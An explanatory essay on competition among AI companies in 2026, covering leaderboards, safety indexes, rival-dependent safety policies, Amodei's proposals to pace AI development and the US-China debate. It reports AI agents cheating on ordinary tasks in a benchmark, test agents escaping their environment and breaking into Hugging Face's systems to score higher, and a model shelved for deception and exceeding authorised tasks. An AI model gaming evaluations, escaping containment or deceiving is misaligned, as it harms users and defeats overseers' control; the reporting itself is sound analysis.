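Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which it also ranks, and by December 2025 its annualized sales exceeded $30 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. The title of a TechCrunch item, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, points to the conflict of interest. The World Bank was in a similar position when it ranked governments that paid it for advice. Nobody has shown that Arena changed a score for a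 customer, and it has published the code that calculates the ratings, as LMArena announced. However, outsiders can run the code only on the portion of votes that Arena releases.

TechCrunch also states that Arena influences funding, product launches and publicity. That is plausible, but well-documented examples from 2026 are lacking. No public account comparable to the Journal's report shows that a change in rank moved a release date or led a company to reorganise that year.

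One reason may be that first place has become less valuable. Gemini 3 Pro, which led Epoch AI's index when it came out, later ranked 55th of 240 models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists added entries on four of the first seven days of October 2026. Arena also now publishes separate rankings for tasks such as coding, search and video, so a company that loses first place in one can advertise its place in another.

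### Ranking companies on safety

Safety rankings show how careful rivals are, which seemed to matter more to the volunteers in the race game than the gap between competitors. If companies care about their place in such rankings, publishing them could make a race safer.

The longest-running safety ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which first appeared in 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company has published a safety plan and whether it protects whistleblowers. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so companies may question its choice of indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and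 Mistral received failing grades.

Companies have responded to the index in at least one small way, by answering a survey that the experts partly rely on. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, said that five leading companies took part for the first time in December 2025. The number was again five in 2026, when Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those four include all three companies with failing grades. Not replying may have lowered their grades, or they may care less about safety and the institute's opinion.

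Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety plan. It may have been responding to its poor rank or to approaching legal deadlines. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated such plans as deadlines neared in the United States and the European Union. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no progress at the company worth highlighting.

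The institute also tells each company how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". World Bank staff gave governments similar advice, and many followed it. It would be better evidence of the index's influence if a company adopted a recommendation soon after a bad grade, when no law required the change and the company had not already begun it.

The grades suggest that companies do best where they can raise their score just by publishing more. In the summary of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, the highest grade for sharing information was a B+, while the highest for preparing for existential dangers was a D+. A ranking can also hide a decline that all the companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta held the first four places even though all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

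On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models instead of companies. It contains 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines results from Gray Swan's site with those reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

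| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan writes and runs the tests itself and keeps the questions private, so a company can't escape a bad result by ignoring a survey, and can't train its models on the answers. The press quickly identified winners. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) opened with how much less OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat.

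Companies also have a commercial reason to care about this benchmark, because customers who give an agent a task want it done honestly. The commercial incentive is weaker for tests of whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, because the likely victims are not the company's customers.

The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether a low ranking will change what any company does. Even a sharp improvement by Google would be hard to attribute to the tracker. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, before the tracker existed, and that model already cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

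## Safety commitments and pauses that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have stated in advance, in their safety rules, that they may weaken their precautions, or carry on when they would otherwise stop, if they conclude that a competitor is careless or has caught up.

### What the policies allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

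OpenAI's reason is that its own caution achieves less once a dangerous system is available. This makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, withholding the same explanation protects few people. It makes less sense for the danger that developers lose control of a model, because each additional badly controlled model adds to the risk.

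The condition that OpenAI must stay more careful than the rival stops it from becoming the least careful company. But if every company adopted the same clause, the others could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. A company that wrongly believed a rival had dropped its safeguards could also weaken its own, and the rival could then cite that as a reason to actually drop its safeguards.

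Google DeepMind gave a similar reason when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry applies them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In September 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A version from October 2024 added a footnote much like OpenAI's later clause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to Time magazine, it now promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful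 developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

| Policy | What the company must believe about rivals | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
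| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers are not adopting similar protections | Leave out some protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic is not the leader | Continue development without the promised delay |

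Only Anthropic's 2026 rule depends directly on who is ahead. The other three depend mainly on how careful rivals are. In the race game, rivals' carefulness was also a better predictor of volunteers' behaviour than who was ahead.

Each company judges its rivals itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI's clause does not require any outside body to agree that a rival has been careless. OpenAI could check some of the facts by testing a rival's released model, for example by trying to get it to help with a weapon. Judging rivals is harder for Anthropic under its 2026 rule, because a rival's best model may be one that only the rival's employees have used.

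Companies also have an interest in how they judge their rivals. A company that wants to release a model sooner has a reason to conclude that its competitors are careless. Anthropic's rule creates an odder conflict, because the company would like customers to think it is ahead but has more freedom if it decides it is not.

### Slowing down while still competing

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once in 2026, so having a close rival does not always stop a company from being cautious.

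The first slowdowns followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

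Many employees doubted that companies could do much more on their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 people at leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

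Anthropic's longest announced delay came two months later. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, when it learns from an enormous quantity of text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

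These decisions show that companies can slow down while their rivals are close, but the companies may not have sacrificed much. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, said that giving up some performance for reliability was good business, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it disclosed the delay, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. The announcement also included other news, but investors evidently did not take the six-week delay as a sign that the company was losing.

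The companies also attributed these slowdowns to what they had learned about their own models and security. GPT-6.1 Astra would have done just as badly on its alignment tests if analysts had put OpenAI two months further ahead or behind. A smaller lead might have made OpenAI's managers more tempted to release the model anyway, but no public account shows how they weighed that.

### Three uses of a lead

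Who was ahead mattered more in Amodei's case for slowing the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
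2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law made that difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that both sides complied.

Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down without China, the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and he thought those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he expected the Chinese projects to be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

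He also wanted to widen the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A bigger lead would give American companies more time to spend on safety before reaching the limit.

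In November Amodei cited the size of AI companies' leads to show how much Anthropic was giving up. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 6-to-12-month range is consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but half of a three-month lead over another American company, so American rivals were the closer threat to Anthropic.

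Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that a leading company can set an example on safety that others feel obliged to match, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and that even the best practices are inadequate.

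Amodei's plan also calls for more time than the American lead would usually allow. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Slowing down until the lead was gone would usually gain less time than he wants, unless export controls widened the lead or China slowed down too.

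### Six weeks that cost two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which used a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI takes over more of the work. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed the run without stopping its research. Its staff could keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the AI models they already had. Lifland thinks the computer model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay.

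Amodei also proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's computer model to estimate how long the waits would delay superintelligence:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
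|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays show Lifland's medians if companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. Even 126 days is well short of a year or two. Gould and Bostock explain that during each waiting period researchers would use the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

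These numbers depend on a forecast of how AI will automate research, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. They also measure only time, and the delay could matter far more than three days of progress would suggest if Anthropic used its six weeks to stop a thief from copying the model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. The estimate for the training run does not include that shift.

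Critics who want a real halt were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the details, he thought the slowdown was much smaller, closer to a drop from 90 to 85.

But a delay that has little effect on progress also gives competitors little help. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's delay shortened its lead by two or three days, so it is hard to argue both that the delay was trivial and that it put America's position at risk.

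### When a lead can pay for safety

One argument for a pause is that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety and still stay ahead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and its companies stop for three. If China continues at the same speed, the Americans are still four months ahead and have had three months to make their systems safer. In the simplest race models, too, a leader that sees a larger gap chooses more safety. The argument works only if the lead is real and longer than the delay, and the people deciding know its size.

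In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by copying a model's weights or secret methods. He adds that leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state. On this view, a delay to improve security may protect more of the lead than it uses up, which makes Anthropic's choice of how to use its six weeks easier to defend.

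The size of the lead is harder to establish. If American officials believed their country was twelve months ahead when it was really four, they might approve a six-month halt and finish two months behind. Published estimates in 2026 varied more than enough to cause such a mistake. Officials could avoid it by acting only on the lowest estimate, but that would leave very little time for safety work.

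Lifland mainly objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The AI Futures Project would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

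Parrack instead measures the lead in computing power. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some research has to happen in sequence. An American company that had lost some of its lead could use the extra speed to regain it, or match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety.

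Most of the American advantage would remain even if research in the two countries went at the same speed. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and an American laboratory matches the half unit that China spends on research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run its models, 17 times as much as China. Chips are also easier to count than months of progress, so an error in estimating the lead is less likely to be as large as the lead itself.

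Parrack considers several ways his plan could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls failing. The possibility that export controls fail is a serious weakness, because the plan makes American caution depend on keeping chips from China. The national total of chips also doesn't help a company that slows down alone. If Anthropic moved half its chips to safety work, OpenAI would still have all of its own.

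The example of the three-month halt may also overstate how much of the American lead would be lost, because it assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed. *America First*, an online essay about pacing, argues that Chinese companies learn from American models and that Kimi K3 was "definitely borrowing something" from them. If so, slower progress in America would slow Chinese companies too, and a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the essay relies on one researcher's rough estimate and acknowledges that Chinese companies have invented important techniques of their own.

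### The charge of handing China the lead

Like Amodei, President Trump thought America was ahead of China, but on 13 September he opposed slowing down because he wanted it to stay ahead, adding that whoever won AI would win. *Politicians to Humanity* (2026), an article originally from Gizmodo, reports that he attacked Amodei on his social media site the next day. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with the president. Amodei thinks a lead gives America time to slow down, while Trump wants to protect it, so a more accurate estimate of its size would not settle their disagreement.

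The objection is strongest against a long halt by one country or company. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concluded that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposed a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. The objection is weaker against a short delay, unless AI progress is accelerating so quickly that a lead of a few days early on becomes a large advantage later.

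The argument against pausing while rivals continue assumes that winning is safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet when writing about China assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government builds them. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks whether the lead would be in models, robots, factories or electricity.

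Amodei's competitors were more sympathetic than the president. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported the call to slow down within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them. Anthropic's rivals had their own reasons to welcome a limit that applied to everyone. Sacks asked why OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow themselves down if they thought their models were dangerous. Both companies slowed down somewhat that autumn, but neither stopped developing new models.

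China's government responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Its foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and Stan reported that Beijing had likened his plan to a Cold War script. Governments rarely respond directly to one person's published account of an AI race. The response was only verbal, and there is no sign that Chinese developers sped up because of the essay.

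China had reason to object, since Amodei was asking for more time for American companies and fewer chips for Chinese ones. Shultz also complained that he had implied, without evidence, that people in China didn't care about losing control of AI. A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

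### Sued for agreeing to slow down

A company that fears its domestic rivals more than China has good reason to want them to slow down when it does. American antitrust law makes this difficult, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

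On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Companies do not break the law merely by behaving alike, so the subscribers would need to show more than similar statements.

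The suit matters because whether a company holds back can depend on what it expects the others to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A public promise to slow down can change those expectations, but it can also look like an offer to a competitor. The legal risk is lower for decisions a company makes alone, such as shelving a model that failed its tests.

Some critics saw the request for a waiver as self-interested, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. An agreement among the leaders could protect them from competition, and the public would have trouble telling whether they had paused for safety or for profit. Placing outside evaluators in the companies could help the public tell. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give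 companies guidance.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement with China would remove the limit Amodei put on an American slowdown, because the United States would not have to stay within its lead if both countries slowed down together. He told CBS News before the summit that everyone had an incentive to get ahead and that the military advantages of doing so were very large. He didn't know whether a shared speed limit was possible, but thought the two countries should try.

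On 23 September, in the week of President Xi's visit to Washington, Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

The visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouragement for further co-operation, steps that Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Neither limits how fast either country develops AI. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular use might build some trust. But a call after an accident would not show how far ahead the other country's unreleased models were, or whether its companies had slowed down.

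Two weeks later, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, was still looking for terms both governments might accept. He argued that China would never agree to a deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal.
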